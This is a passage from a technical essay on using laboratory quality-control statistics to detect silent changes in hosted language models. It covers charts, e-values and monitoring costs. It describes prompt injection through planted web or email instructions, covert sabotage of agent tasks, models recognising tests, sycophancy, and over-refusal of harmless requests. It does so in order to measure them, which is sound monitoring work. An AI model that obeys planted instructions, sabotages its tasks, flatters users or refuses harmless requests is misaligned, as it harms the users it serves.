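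If a model's weights are open, the organiser can also run an authentic copy on its own computers and use the copy's refusal rate as a reference value, although that rate depends on the organiser's choice of serving software and settings. If all four hosts refuse 36% of the questions and the copy refuses 31%, the hosts may share something that the copy lacks, such as lower numerical precision. This check can also reveal a difference that has existed since the first round. Nobody outside the provider can run it on a closed model.

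A reference copy does not reveal faults in the model itself, and neither does comparison with other models that share them. Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 test runs, which were spread over 13 months. A scheme that used the models' average result as its standard would have treated some favouritism as normal.

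### What exists already

Stability Arena is the nearest thing to such a scheme. This website publishes the results of Stability Monitor, the system that repeatedly compares short responses from an endpoint. For a model with several hosts, the site measures how far each host's responses are from the pooled responses of all the others, then divides this distance by the median distance for all hosts to get a divergence ratio. A ratio of 2 means that a host is twice as far from the rest as the median host is.

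Leshin and colleagues point out that the ratio is sensitive to individual outliers but not to uniform shifts. An update that reached the hosts one at a time would make each appear as an outlier in turn, but one that reached them all at once might not change the ratio.

The ratio also depends on how much the hosts normally differ. If the median distance is 0.01, a host at 0.03 has a ratio of 3, although the difference may be trivial. If the median is 0.10, a host at 0.15 has a ratio of only 1.5, although it is five times as far from the others as the first host was. Laboratory z scores have the same weakness when they are based on the participants' scatter, and *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* warns that widely scattered results make them misleading. A scheme for hosted models could avoid this by setting the allowed standard deviation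 in advance, based on how large a difference would matter to users.

Stability Arena shows that hosts of the same model can differ consistently. Over two days in November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared several hosts of Kimi K2 and found that each host's responses resembled one another more than they resembled any other host's. This supports treating each host's customers as a peer group. But the site sends all the requests itself, so it cannot show whether ordinary customers in different regions or with different accounts get the same service. It also does change detection rather than behaviour tracking, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean that the refusal rate differs.

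*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, require any paper whose main claims depend on a hosted model to include a small set of test prompts, machine-readable details of the model and settings, and a script that repeats the tests. The prompts would check properties that should stay constant, such as whether the model refuses a certain request or returns data in the right format. A reader who could not reproduce a result could run the script to see whether the model had changed.

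The proposal would require little from each paper and would produce hundreds of dated baselines. However, it compares an endpoint with its own past, so a fault present during the original research would become part of the baseline. Results from different papers would also be hard to combine unless the papers shared some prompts. ICML could solve this by asking every paper that uses a given model to include the same 20 questions along with its own.

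### Who could run it, and with which prompts

The organiser would have to be independent of the providers, because it would hold the unused prompts and publish results that could lose a provider customers. A professional society or a university could do this. The scheme could start small, as Spain's society for laboratory medicine did when it began its biochemistry programmes in 1977 with 60 laboratories and help from its French counterpart. Project VAIL, the company behind Stability Arena, already has much of the software, but would need to recruit participants and add graders for particular behaviours.

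Providers' terms could be an obstacle, because six of the nine sets of terms that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking or competitive uses. The organiser should check the terms before recruiting participants, particularly if it plans to publish results that name hosts.

Once a round is over, the provider has all 200 questions and may train on them, so the organiser has to retire questions regularly. Replacing them all at once makes it harder to compare rounds. Suppose half of the questions in the organiser's collection have a 10% chance of being refused and half have a 50% chance. A new random set of 200 will be slightly more or less likely to be refused than the last, which raises the standard error of the difference between two rounds from 1.2 points to about 2.3. The table shows how clearly a rise in the refusal rate from 31% to 36% would stand out.

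| Questions repeated from the previous round | Size of a 5-point rise |
|---|---|
| All 200 | 4.2 standard errors |
| 100, comparing only those | 3.0 standard errors |
| None | 2.2 standard errors |

Repeating half the questions is a reasonable compromise. Each question would be used in two rounds, and the organiser could then publish it so that others could check the results. Choosing equal numbers of questions at each refusal level would also make new sets more alike.

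Ristea and Mavroudis recommend permanently keeping one set of prompts public and another private. Anyone could repeat a check with the public set, and the organiser would change the private set over time. If results changed on the private prompts but not on the public ones, the public prompts would no longer be a good guide to the model's behaviour.

A provider that can recognise test prompts could answer them differently. The alternative to testing is attestation, in which the provider supplies technical proof of what it is running. In Ristea and Mavroudis's version, the model runs in a protected part of the hardware, which records the weights and serving configuration at startup. The hardware then signs each response with a key tied to that record. A customer can check the signature without seeing the weights, and any change in the configuration produces a different record.

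Attestation works only if the provider agrees to it and sets it up honestly, and offering it to all customers would take expensive engineering. Detailed attestation records might also change as often as OpenAI's system fingerprints, even when the model's behaviour barely changes. A signed record could prove that the provider had replaced a filter, but customers would still need control prompts to find out whether the new filter refused more of their questions.

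### What the law requires of providers

Providers have some legal duties to document their models, but this documentation is a poor substitute for telling customers about each change. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the European Union's AI Act as requiring providers to document a model's architecture, training and data, with risk assessments and ongoing audits for models with high-risk uses or systemic risk. Facchini adds that a company offering a high-risk system must monitor it throughout its life, even if the system depends on another company's model. The company offering the system may be responsible for a change it neither made nor heard about, because Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

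California's SB 53 comes closer to requiring providers to report changes. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it requires them to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". A new model released under an old name would presumably count. It is much less clear whether a revised filter or system prompt would, even if it raised refusals from 31% to 42%. A customer who relied on this law alone could miss many changes that control prompts are meant to detect.

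Some laws also accept test results for longer than models stay the same. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. When Facchini repeated an investment test on GPT-4.1 a year later, using the same dated model name, the model's pattern of bias had changed significantly. Facchini ran too few repeats to measure the normal variation between runs, so the result is stronger evidence that an old audit can mislead than that OpenAI altered the model.

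In October 2026, Facchini examined the public terms and documentation of five model providers and one host, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. The documentation promises notice before a model is retired, from two or three weeks at Together AI to six months at OpenAI and Mistral, but the companies can edit these promises at any time. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of six, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or legal reasons.

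Sten Westgard advises laboratories to write performance standards into their contracts with manufacturers, with penalties for missing them. A large customer of a hosted model could try to negotiate similar terms, such as 30 days' notice of any change to the model, filters or system prompt, and the right to leave without charge if refusals on an agreed set of questions rise by more than five points. Results from a comparison scheme would help the customer enforce such a clause, because the provider could not easily blame the change on one customer's software.

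## False alarms, missed changes and the cost of checking

The helpline company's chart tracks one behaviour, but a working monitor would track several, and each extra chart adds false alarms. Suppose the company charts 12 behaviours once a day, each with its own control prompts. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that at least one chart crosses a 2 SD limit on a given day is 1 − 0.9545¹², or 43%. With 3 SD limits, the chance falls to about 3%, or about 12 false alarms a year.

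Laboratories face the same arithmetic. With 20 tests and two controls for each, a single round of controls has 40 chances of a false alarm. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, conclude that a laboratory using 2 SD limits must expect at least one test to look faulty in every round. (If the results are independent, this happens in 84% of rounds.)

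A monitor can give far more false alarms than expected if its results are not independent. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, randomly split the users of a business-analysis program in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. The halves had no real difference, so every alarm was false. A 2 SD test that treated each exchange as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, compared with the 28% that seven independent tests would give. A few heavy users could change a rate by themselves.

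Ren and Ahn then treated each user as one unit and set the limits from half of the splits. On the other half, the seven measures together gave a false alarm 4.5% of the time, but the test could no longer reliably detect moderate changes in some measures. It had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point rise in failed answers, while the rate at which users repeated their requests had to rise by 18 points for the same chance of detection.

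### How many alarms are real

Whether 12 false alarms a year are tolerable depends on how many real changes there are to find. Log probability tracking detected an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a single 3 SD chart that caught every change would give 0.86 real alarms and about one false alarm a year, so just under half of its alarms would be real. With 12 charts, the share falls to 7%, even if every real change shows up on one of them.

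The 0.86 comes mostly from open models hosted by companies that didn't develop them. xAI, OpenAI and DeepSeek, which serve their own models, had one suspected change between them in 9.8 endpoint-years, or about 0.1 a year, but a single event is compatible with any rate up to about 0.6. The rate in the border-input trial was higher, at 2.4 changes a year.

| Real changes per year | Share of alarms that are real, one chart | Share with 12 charts |
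|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 71% | 17% |
| 0.86 | 47% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.9% |

These shares are probably too high, because the rates include any kind of change in a model's outputs. If only one change in four affected a charted behaviour, the 7% would fall to 2%, or one real change in every fifty alarms, and engineers would soon stop investigating them.

Laboratory practice also depends on how often faults occur. In *Design of Cost-Effective QC Procedures for Clinical Chemistry Assays*, Westgard (1988) modelled the cost of control measurements, repeated runs and missed errors. When errors affected 10% of runs, doubling the controls from two to four per run saved money. At 1%, two controls were the better choice. Westgard therefore recommends a high detection rate for unstable methods, even if false alarms are frequent, and a low false-alarm rate for stable ones. At 0.86 changes a year, a change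 begins on about one day in 420, so a hosted model clearly counts as a stable method.

### Wider limits

The simplest remedy is to widen the limits until all 12 charts together give as many false alarms as one chart did before. On an ordinary chart, this requires limits of 3.69 SD. A very large change of 4 SD would still cause an alarm within two days on average. But for a rise in the helpline's refusal rate from 30% to 35%, the wider limits would increase the average wait for an alarm from 17 days to 84.

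A CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from day to day, achieves the same reduction in false alarms with a much smaller delay in detection. With k = 0.5 and the usual limit of h = 5, twelve CUSUMs give about nine false alarms a year and detect the rise to 35% in about six days. Raising h to 7.2 cuts the false alarms to about one a year and adds only two or three days to the detection time.

An error in the baseline mean reduces this gain. After 28 days of baseline runs, a typical error would cause a false alarm about every 900 days instead of every 4,300. With 100 baseline days, the typical error is half as large, and a false alarm would occur about every 2,300 days.

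Much larger monitoring projects need even wider limits. Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to compare 189 endpoints with their own recent past every hour, making about 375,000 comparisons in all, and reported 37 changes. Even with normally distributed noise, a limit of 3 SD above the average would have produced about 500 false alarms. A limit of about 4.5 SD would have reduced the expected number to one. Their limit of 12 SD allows for noise with much heavier tails, which server load and mixed hardware could well produce. They also required a minimum absolute change, because even 12 SD can be trivial on a very steady endpoint.

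In the border-input trial, Chauvin and colleagues instead required a change to persist for at least four days. This is a good way to ignore brief disturbances, but it would miss a bad system prompt that the provider removed within hours. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which lasted about four days, would have been a borderline case.

### E-values

Many monitoring scripts run a standard statistical test every day and give an alarm when the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed, falls below 0.05. This is worse than using 3 SD limits. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that testing this way for a year will almost certainly produce false alarms. The 5% false alarm rate applies only to a single test fixed in advance.

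E-values are designed for repeated checking. An e-value is a measure of evidence that cannot be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Suppose the helpline company starts with one point and each day stakes half of its points on the refusal rate being above 30%. If it is, the points are multiplied by 1.5, and if the rate is below 30%, they are multiplied by 0.5. (A day at exactly 30% leaves them alone.) When the model has not changed, high and low days are equally likely, so the expected multiplier is

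0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

Nobody can expect to profit from a fair bet, so a large total is evidence that the bet is no longer fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α while the bet is fair is at most α, however long the betting goes on. If the model hasn't changed, an alarm set at 20 points therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, even if the company checks every day for ten years.

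Eight high days in a row bring the total to 1.5⁸, or 25.6, which sets off the alarm. If one day is low, the alarm takes 11 days. A second bet, this one on low days, would test for a fall in refusals, with the limit for both bets raised to 40.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that this protection reduces statistical power. In the helpline example, if the refusal rate rises to 35% on the day the betting starts, the alarm comes after about ten days. But while nothing has changed, the total typically shrinks by 13% a day. After a year without a change, it would be so small that the company would need nearly six months of high refusal rates to reach 20. Farran's monitor starts a new bet at every step with a small part of the original stake, which would shorten the delay to about six weeks. A CUSUM would take about a week, so it is the better everyday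 tool if its assumptions roughly hold. E-values make more sense where a false alarm would have serious consequences, for instance if the company plans to accuse its provider of breaking a contract.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared the two approaches on a related problem, detecting changes in a model used as a grader. Each method tracked the difference between the grader's scores and human scores for a fixed set of answers. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated at every new score, gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged series in one data set and 67% in another. An e-value method gave them on 3%. When Li replaced the grader with a different version, the e-value method detected the change in at least 97% of runs on the first data set and 83% on the second. Page–Hinkley, an older method closely related to the CUSUM, detected it in only 8% and 40%. However, such charts are sensitive to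 their settings, so results from one setting are limited evidence against them.

E-values also help with many charts. False-discovery control limits the expected share of signals that are false, instead of the chance of any false signal. With 12 charts and a target of 10%, the company sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least

12/(0.1 × k) = 120/k.

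It then signals a change on the k charts with the largest e-values. One chart alone would need an e-value of 120. If the three largest e-values are 70, 65 and 45, the third exceeds 120/3 = 40, so all three charts signal. The method therefore helps most when an update changes several behaviours at once. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, it remains valid however the tests depend on each other, which matters when all 12 charts share the same servers.

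*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of control wherever many monitors run at once. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) draws on the same procedure for automated searches for unknown model behaviours, where far more than 12 false findings are possible. But when nothing has changed, every signal on the helpline company's charts is false, so a 10% limit on false discoveries becomes a 10% limit on the chance of any signal at all. A single affected chart still needs about as much evidence as before.

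### A cheap detector first

Another way to have fewer false alarms is to run the 12 behaviour charts only when a change detector, such as log probability tracking, gives an alarm. Dolin and colleagues propose the same order for medical prediction models. Their first test looks for any change in the data. A second test runs only if the first finds a change, and it checks whether performance has fallen by more than τ, a threshold the user sets in advance.

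Suppose a change detector gives one false alarm a month and catches 90% of real changes, and each alarm triggers one full run of all 12 sets of control prompts with 3 SD limits. Each full run has a 3.2% chance of a false alarm, so about 0.4 false alarms a year (12 × 3.2%) pass both stages. If there are 0.86 real changes a year and the full run catches every one that reaches it, two-thirds of the final alarms are real, compared with 7% for daily charts. The company also needs about 13 full runs a year instead of 365.

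A change that the detector misses does not trigger the full run. A daily chart may show tomorrow a change that it missed today, but if an update leaves the detector's own prompts unaffected, repeating the test will not reveal it. The missed 10% is also unlikely to be random. Small LoRA updates are hard to detect, and so are changes that appear only later in a response, because the cheapest detectors read one token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They consider such changes rare, but this one might matter to a company whose customers need complete answers.

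The cheap stage also cannot be used on some endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. On two others, the provider hid the reasoning they needed to read.

Doing a full run on a fixed date each month, whether or not the detector has signalled, limits the harm from missed changes. The first full run after a missed change would then come about 15 days later on average. This is well worth the additional 12 runs and about 0.4 false alarms a year.

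Li tested a more gradual design, in which a cheap grader scores every response and an expensive one scores a sample. The sampling rate starts at a minimum and rises as evidence of a change accumulates. The choice of minimum strongly affected the results. With a 2% minimum and infrequent checks of the grader, the design cost about a fifth as much as using the expensive grader on every response, but it missed most of the real declines. Li also found it no better than a fixed sampling rate for the faintest changes.

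Laboratories also use a two-stage system, but in the opposite order. They start the morning, when faults are most likely, with a sensitive start-up rule, then switch to a monitoring rule with few false alarms once the analyser has passed. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* (Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Barcelona hospital applied this system to 35 tests. The hospital required at least 90% detection at start-up and at most 5% false alarms afterwards. Its first design had seven plans, too many to manage without automation, so it used two general plans and made exceptions for ten tests. For the least precise methods, no start-up rule reached 90% detection, and the only solution was to use a better method.

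Both laboratory stages measure the substance the doctor wants to know about, so the second can catch what the first missed, whereas a change detector and a refusal chart measure different things. The helpline company can still use two stages by treating an announced update, a new snapshot or a confirmed alarm as a start-up. It would run every behaviour set several times a day with tight limits for a week or two, then return to the rules that raise fewer alarms.

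### What sensitivity costs

Chauvin and colleagues calculated the cost of sampling an endpoint every hour for a year, assuming prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received.

| Method | Sent each hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 request for one token | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 15 requests for one token | $2.2 |
| Model equality testing | 25 requests for up to 50 tokens | $146 |
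| Algebra questions | 100 requests for five tokens | $332 |

The two cheapest methods are also the most sensitive to small changes. But a customer whose provider offers neither token probabilities nor very low temperatures has to pay for many longer responses.

Providers can also make checking more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 for customers using it through the gateway OpenRouter. If every response used all 16, log probability tracking would cost about $1.70 a year instead of 14 cents. That is still trivial, but even small daily costs can become too much for volunteers. A project called DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, and its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

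Behaviour charts cost more because they need whole answers and a grader. At the same prices, asking 200 questions a day, with 50 tokens per question and 200 per answer, costs $186 a year. Li's stronger grader, at $0.00156 per response, adds $114. Twelve of these charts would cost about $3,600 a year, while the two-stage design with a monthly full run would cost about $250. If the model used 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, a single chart would cost about $1,900 a year, excluding grading.

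Investigating alarms can easily cost more than the tokens used to run the checks. If each investigation takes $500 of an engineer's time, 12 false alarms a year cost $6,000.

### Setting the limits

A company can choose its limits by adding up two yearly costs. One is the number of false alarms, F, times the cost of investigating each, C. The other is the number of real changes, r, times the average days until detection, D, times the harm done per day, H:

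yearly cost = F × C + r × D × H.

The table applies this to 12 CUSUMs with k = 0.5. The calculation uses a cost of $500 per investigation and a rate of 0.86 changes a year, each of which shifts one behaviour by as much as the helpline's rise from 30% to 35%.

| Limit h | False alarms per year | Days to detect | Yearly cost if harm is $1,000 a day | Yearly cost if harm is $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
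| 4 | 26 | 5.0 | $17,200 | $55,800 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.1 | $9,900 | $56,800 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 7.1 | $7,800 | $63,100 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 8.2 | $7,700 | $71,200 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 9.3 | $8,200 | $80,100 |

Raising h by 1 divides the false alarms by about 2.7 and adds about 1.1 days of delay. The cost is therefore lowest when

F ≈ 1.1 × r × H/C.

If the harm is $1,000 a day, the company should accept about two false alarms a year. At $10,000 a day, it should accept about 19. If real changes happen only once every ten years, the figure for $1,000 a day drops to one false alarm every four or five years. The rate of real changes matters as much as the harm, and the company knows least about that rate. But the cost curve is fairly flat near its minimum, so a rough estimate is enough.

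To use this, the company first decides, for each behaviour, the smallest change worth catching and estimates what a day of it would cost. It then estimates the cost of an investigation, including the time of anyone who has to stop other work. From these estimates it sets the number of false alarms it will accept each year, which it need not divide equally among its charts. A chart of dangerous requests that the model should always refuse should have tight limits and a large share of the false alarms, while a chart of answer length can have wide limits. Even after retesting had found changes too small to matter to patients, one laboratory scientist whom Paxton interviewed would "rather err on that side" than give up detection to reduce false alarms, which is reasonable when a missed error can injure someone.

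Finally, the company should test the limits on data from a period with no known model changes, as Ren and Ahn did. If the charts signal much more often than the budget allows, the results are probably less independent or less normally distributed than the calculation assumed.

### When an alarm sounds

The most common response to a failed control in laboratories is to run it again. In a survey of over 1,280 laboratories, 75% said they repeat the control, and over 5% keep repeating it until it passes (Sten Westgard, *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results*, 2025). Repeating is tempting because failures are frequent. Just over half of the laboratories use 2 SD limits on every test, and a third have a control failure every day.

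Repeating until the control passes can hide a real fault. If an analyser has shifted by 2 SD, half of its control results will still fall inside 2 SD limits, so the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 88%. Westgard QC's *Repeating the control* (2026) points out that a control repeated until it passes always ends with a result within limits, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the earlier failures were real. Gruber and colleagues advise measuring a fresh vial, in case the old one has deteriorated. This rules out bad control material, but a single pass with a fresh vial is also weak evidence that the analyser is sound.

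A single repeat run would mislead the helpline company even more easily, because if the refusal rate has really risen to 35%, the repeat has a 94% chance of falling inside the 3 SD limits. It would be better to decide in advance to send the questions four more times over the next two days and judge only the average of those new runs. The average excludes the run that caused the alarm because that run was singled out for being extreme. If the runs vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of about 1.75 points. If the company confirms an alarm only when this average exceeds 32.9%, it will confirm 5% of false alarms and 89% of those caused by a real rise to 35%. Of the 12 false alarms a year expected across 12 charts with 3 SD limits, fewer than one would be confirmed.

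While the new runs are under way, the company can compare its saved requests with earlier ones and then check the grader, which may itself be a hosted model that has changed. Li's method has the grader repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. If the grader's scores for them change, the grader has changed. In Li's tests with a stricter scoring prompt, this correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one data set and in all 120 on the other. The method needed 200 answers and frequent checks. With 50 answers checked a quarter as often, a large artificial change in the grader usually looked like a decline in the product.

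If the alarm is confirmed, a laboratory stops reporting results until it has found the fault. A helpline can rarely shut down, but *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists milder steps, such as switching to a fallback, sending some cases to a person or suspending one feature. The company could send questions about medicine doses to its pharmacists and leave the rest to the model. It should also check the provider's changelog and ask other customers whether they see the same thing, since providers have often declined to explain.

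The company then needs to know when the change began, which is usually before the alarm. On a CUSUM, a simple estimate is the day after the running total was last at zero. Farran's monitor compares the results before and after every possible starting date and selects the date where they differ most.

Once the company has dated the change, it can look for customers who got bad answers. Gruber and colleagues describe how laboratories do this by retesting patients' samples in batches of ten, working backwards from the alarm until a whole batch needs no correction. With batches of ten, this rule would often end the company's search too soon. If the model wrongly refuses an extra 5% of borderline questions, a batch of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of the extra refusals. With batches of 100, the chance is below 1%.

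## Which alignment-relevant behaviours can be tracked

The helpline company chose to chart refusals partly because they are easy to count. Other users may care more about whether a model flatters people, lies to them or sabotages the work it does for them, and some of these behaviours are much harder to chart.

To be tracked, a behaviour must meet four conditions. It must occur often enough to appear several times in a run of affordable size. Graders must score it consistently. Results on the control prompts must predict what the model does in real use, a requirement that clinical laboratories call commutability. And the score must not depend on whether the model interprets the prompt as a test.

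Public benchmarks are a reasonable source of ideas for control prompts, but few come with evidence of commutability. Safety benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often lacked feedback on how others used their work. Those at companies said the evaluations used for real decisions did not include published benchmarks.

### Refusals

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks in August 2026. The models refused between 81% and 98% of the 313 harmful requests in one benchmark, StrongREJECT. Like the helpline company's plainly dangerous requests, such prompts can reveal the loss of a safeguard but not a small change.

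A chart of responses to harmful requests should also separate the model's refusals from requests blocked by the provider's filter. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Claude Opus 5 refused 60% and Anthropic's filter blocked a further 35%. If Anthropic loosened the filter and the model refused those requests itself, users would get the same protection, but a chart of the model's refusals would jump. The provider's error codes usually show whether the model or the filter stopped a request, so a user can chart refusals, filter blocks and their total.

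Refusals of harmless requests are easier to track. The six models refused 15% to 45% of the requests in FalseReject (2025), a collection of requests that look dangerous but are not. Older collections have become too easy. On XSTest, for example, no model refused more than 2.8%.

Some evidence also suggests that these benchmarks measure a common tendency. In Jordan's figures, the six models rank in nearly the same order on FalseReject as on OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts. Only the two that refused least, Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, swap places. The match holds only for written refusals. Counting filter blocks too would move Opus 5 from the lowest refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard to the third highest.

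Ordinary requests lead to far fewer refusals than borderline ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and found refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3%. At 3%, a run of 200 prompts would contain about six refusals, so a user needs either borderline prompts or thousands of ordinary ones to track refusals.

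The refusal rate depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. On the biology research prompts of *RefusalBench* (2026), it is 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% if partial answers and non-responses count too. Searching for stock phrases takes little effort but is unreliable. On Jordan's prompts, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two graders found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. Charting partial answers separately would show a model shifting from refusing to hedging.

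Choosing prompts only because the model answers them inconsistently can also change what the chart measures. In *The Instability of Safety*, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with about a fifth of those on hacking or misinformation and none of the 15 on self-harm. A control set chosen this way would mostly track the model's copyright policy. The helpline company avoids this problem by starting from questions about medicines.

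### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is common enough to chart. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a grader model to detect it in conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The grader flagged 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude's view and 9% otherwise.

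Control conversations should therefore include pushback. At a rate of 18%, a run of 200 such conversations would contain about 36 cases, and the measured rate would have an SD of 2.7 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews sycophancy tests, including SYCON Bench (2025), which measures how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure.

Scoring sycophancy is harder, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* addresses this by labelling each user claim for validity, stakes and how open the question is, so that the grader can determine when the model should disagree. Graders still make mistakes. The grader in *SyPS* (2026), which tests how sycophancy varies with prompt wording, agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*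 (2026), pairs of grader models disagreed on 10% to 22% of conversations, mostly ambiguous ones.

Suppose that a grader mislabels 13.6% of sycophantic responses and 13.6% of the others. A true rate p then appears on the chart as

0.864p + 0.136(1 − p) = 0.136 + 0.728p.

With this grader, a true rate of 9% would appear as 20%, and a 10-point rise would appear as a 7.3-point rise. The charted rate is therefore a poor guide to the true rate, but changes in it can still indicate real changes as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Detecting a small change from 9% would take nearly four times as many responses as with a perfect grader.

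### Honesty and confidence

A model can give a wrong answer without lying, because it may have no better information. The MASK benchmark (2025) tries to separate honesty from accuracy. A user can do this with pairs of prompts in separate sessions. One prompt asks for a fact neutrally, and the other asks for the same fact in a situation where the model has a reason to answer falsely, such as acting as a sales assistant for a product with a known defect. The user then charts how often the two answers contradict each other. This rate depends on how strong the pressure is, so the user can adjust the prompts until contradictions are frequent enough to chart.

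Asking a grader whether a response seems honest works much less well. When Ren and Ahn had two Claude models check the same conversations for overclaiming, one model flagged 53 cases and the other flagged 15, and the researchers dropped the item. Narrower questions can help. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.63 when they judged directly how each conversation had turned out for the user. It rose to 0.81 when they answered yes-or-no questions about specific events and a fixed rule turned the answers into an outcome.

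A user can track how well calibrated a model's confidence is without a grader. The user asks questions with known answers, has the model state how likely it is to be right, and charts the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. A model that states 90% on average and gets 75% right has a gap of 15 points. With 200 questions, the SD of the gap is about 3 points. An update that made the model more accurate would also narrow this gap, so the user should chart confidence and accuracy separately too.

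A model can easily recognise a quiz as a test, but this may matter less when tracking confidence than when tracking refusals. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work that found models more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations.

### Political even-handedness

The usual way to measure political even-handedness is to send matched prompts about opposing sides and compare the responses. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Anthropic's Paired Prompts test (2025) covers 60 categories and nine types of task. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses pairs such as Obama and Reagan, and checks separately whether tone and amount of help are the same for both. If the user sends the two prompts in a pair in separate sessions, neither looks much like a test of bias.

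The choice of statistic matters because noise alone can look like political bias. *Polistemics* (2026) scores how well models handle questions about political parties' positions, and reports the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated party. The average gap was 4.7 points for a GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. This gap is never negative, so noise does not average out to zero. With seven parties and an SD of 2 points for each score, a model that treated every party equally would show an average gap of 5.4 points.

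A chart should therefore track a fixed difference, such as one named party's score minus another's, which averages zero if the model treats them equally. The charted questions should also include some for which the model lacks good information. When *Polistemics* gave Qwen no information on the parties' positions, the German party Die Linke scored 28 points below the others, although party scores were 94% to 99% when the information was good.

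### Injected instructions

An agent that reads web pages or emails may encounter planted instructions, such as a request to forward the user's files. It should keep following the system prompt and the user instead. A program can easily score this by checking whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. WASP (2025) also records the attacker's partial progress separately from completed attacks.

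Resistance to prompt injection varies widely between models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran 300 items from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, on models released in 2024 and 2025. Among the 18 models that completed all three of the paper's main benchmarks, resistance ranged from 31% to 94%. A user can choose attacks that succeed about half the time on the model being tracked, as with borderline refusal questions.

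Unusable responses can distort the result. The InjecAgent scores cover only valid outputs, which made up as little as 38.7% of one model's responses. If such a model resisted 90% of the attacks in its valid outputs, its resistance across all responses could be anywhere from 35% to 96%. The main problem is commutability, because real attackers keep changing their methods. A fixed set of attacks can show that an update has weakened a known defence, but the user needs new attacks to learn whether the model resists current methods.

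### Sabotage and other rare behaviours

Deception and sabotage in agent tasks are the hardest behaviours to chart. Suppose a model secretly sabotages a small share of its programming tasks, and a user runs 300 tasks and finds no sabotage. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The user can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%.

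Suppose the user knows the normal rate is 0.1% and wants to detect a rise to 0.5%. In a single check of 1,340 tasks, an alarm at four or more cases would detect the rise 90% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. Repeated checks need a lower false-alarm rate. Reducing it to 0.3%, about the same as for the 1-3s rule, requires 2,350 tasks and an alarm at eight or more cases.

For one-line questions, this would cost a few dollars. A long agent task might receive 50,000 tokens and send a million in total, because the agent repeatedly rereads its own work. At the prices in the earlier cost comparison ($3 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received), each task would cost $3.60 and each check about $8,500. Monthly checks would cost about $100,000 a year, excluding the cost of grading the results.

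When the behaviour is this rare, false flags can outnumber real cases. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of honest work, a check of 2,350 tasks produces about 23 false flags and two or three real cases, so people have to read every flagged record. A grader can also agree with people on almost every record and still miss all the real cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two graders that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 medical notes. One catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones, while the other misses every unsafe note.

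### Milder substitutes

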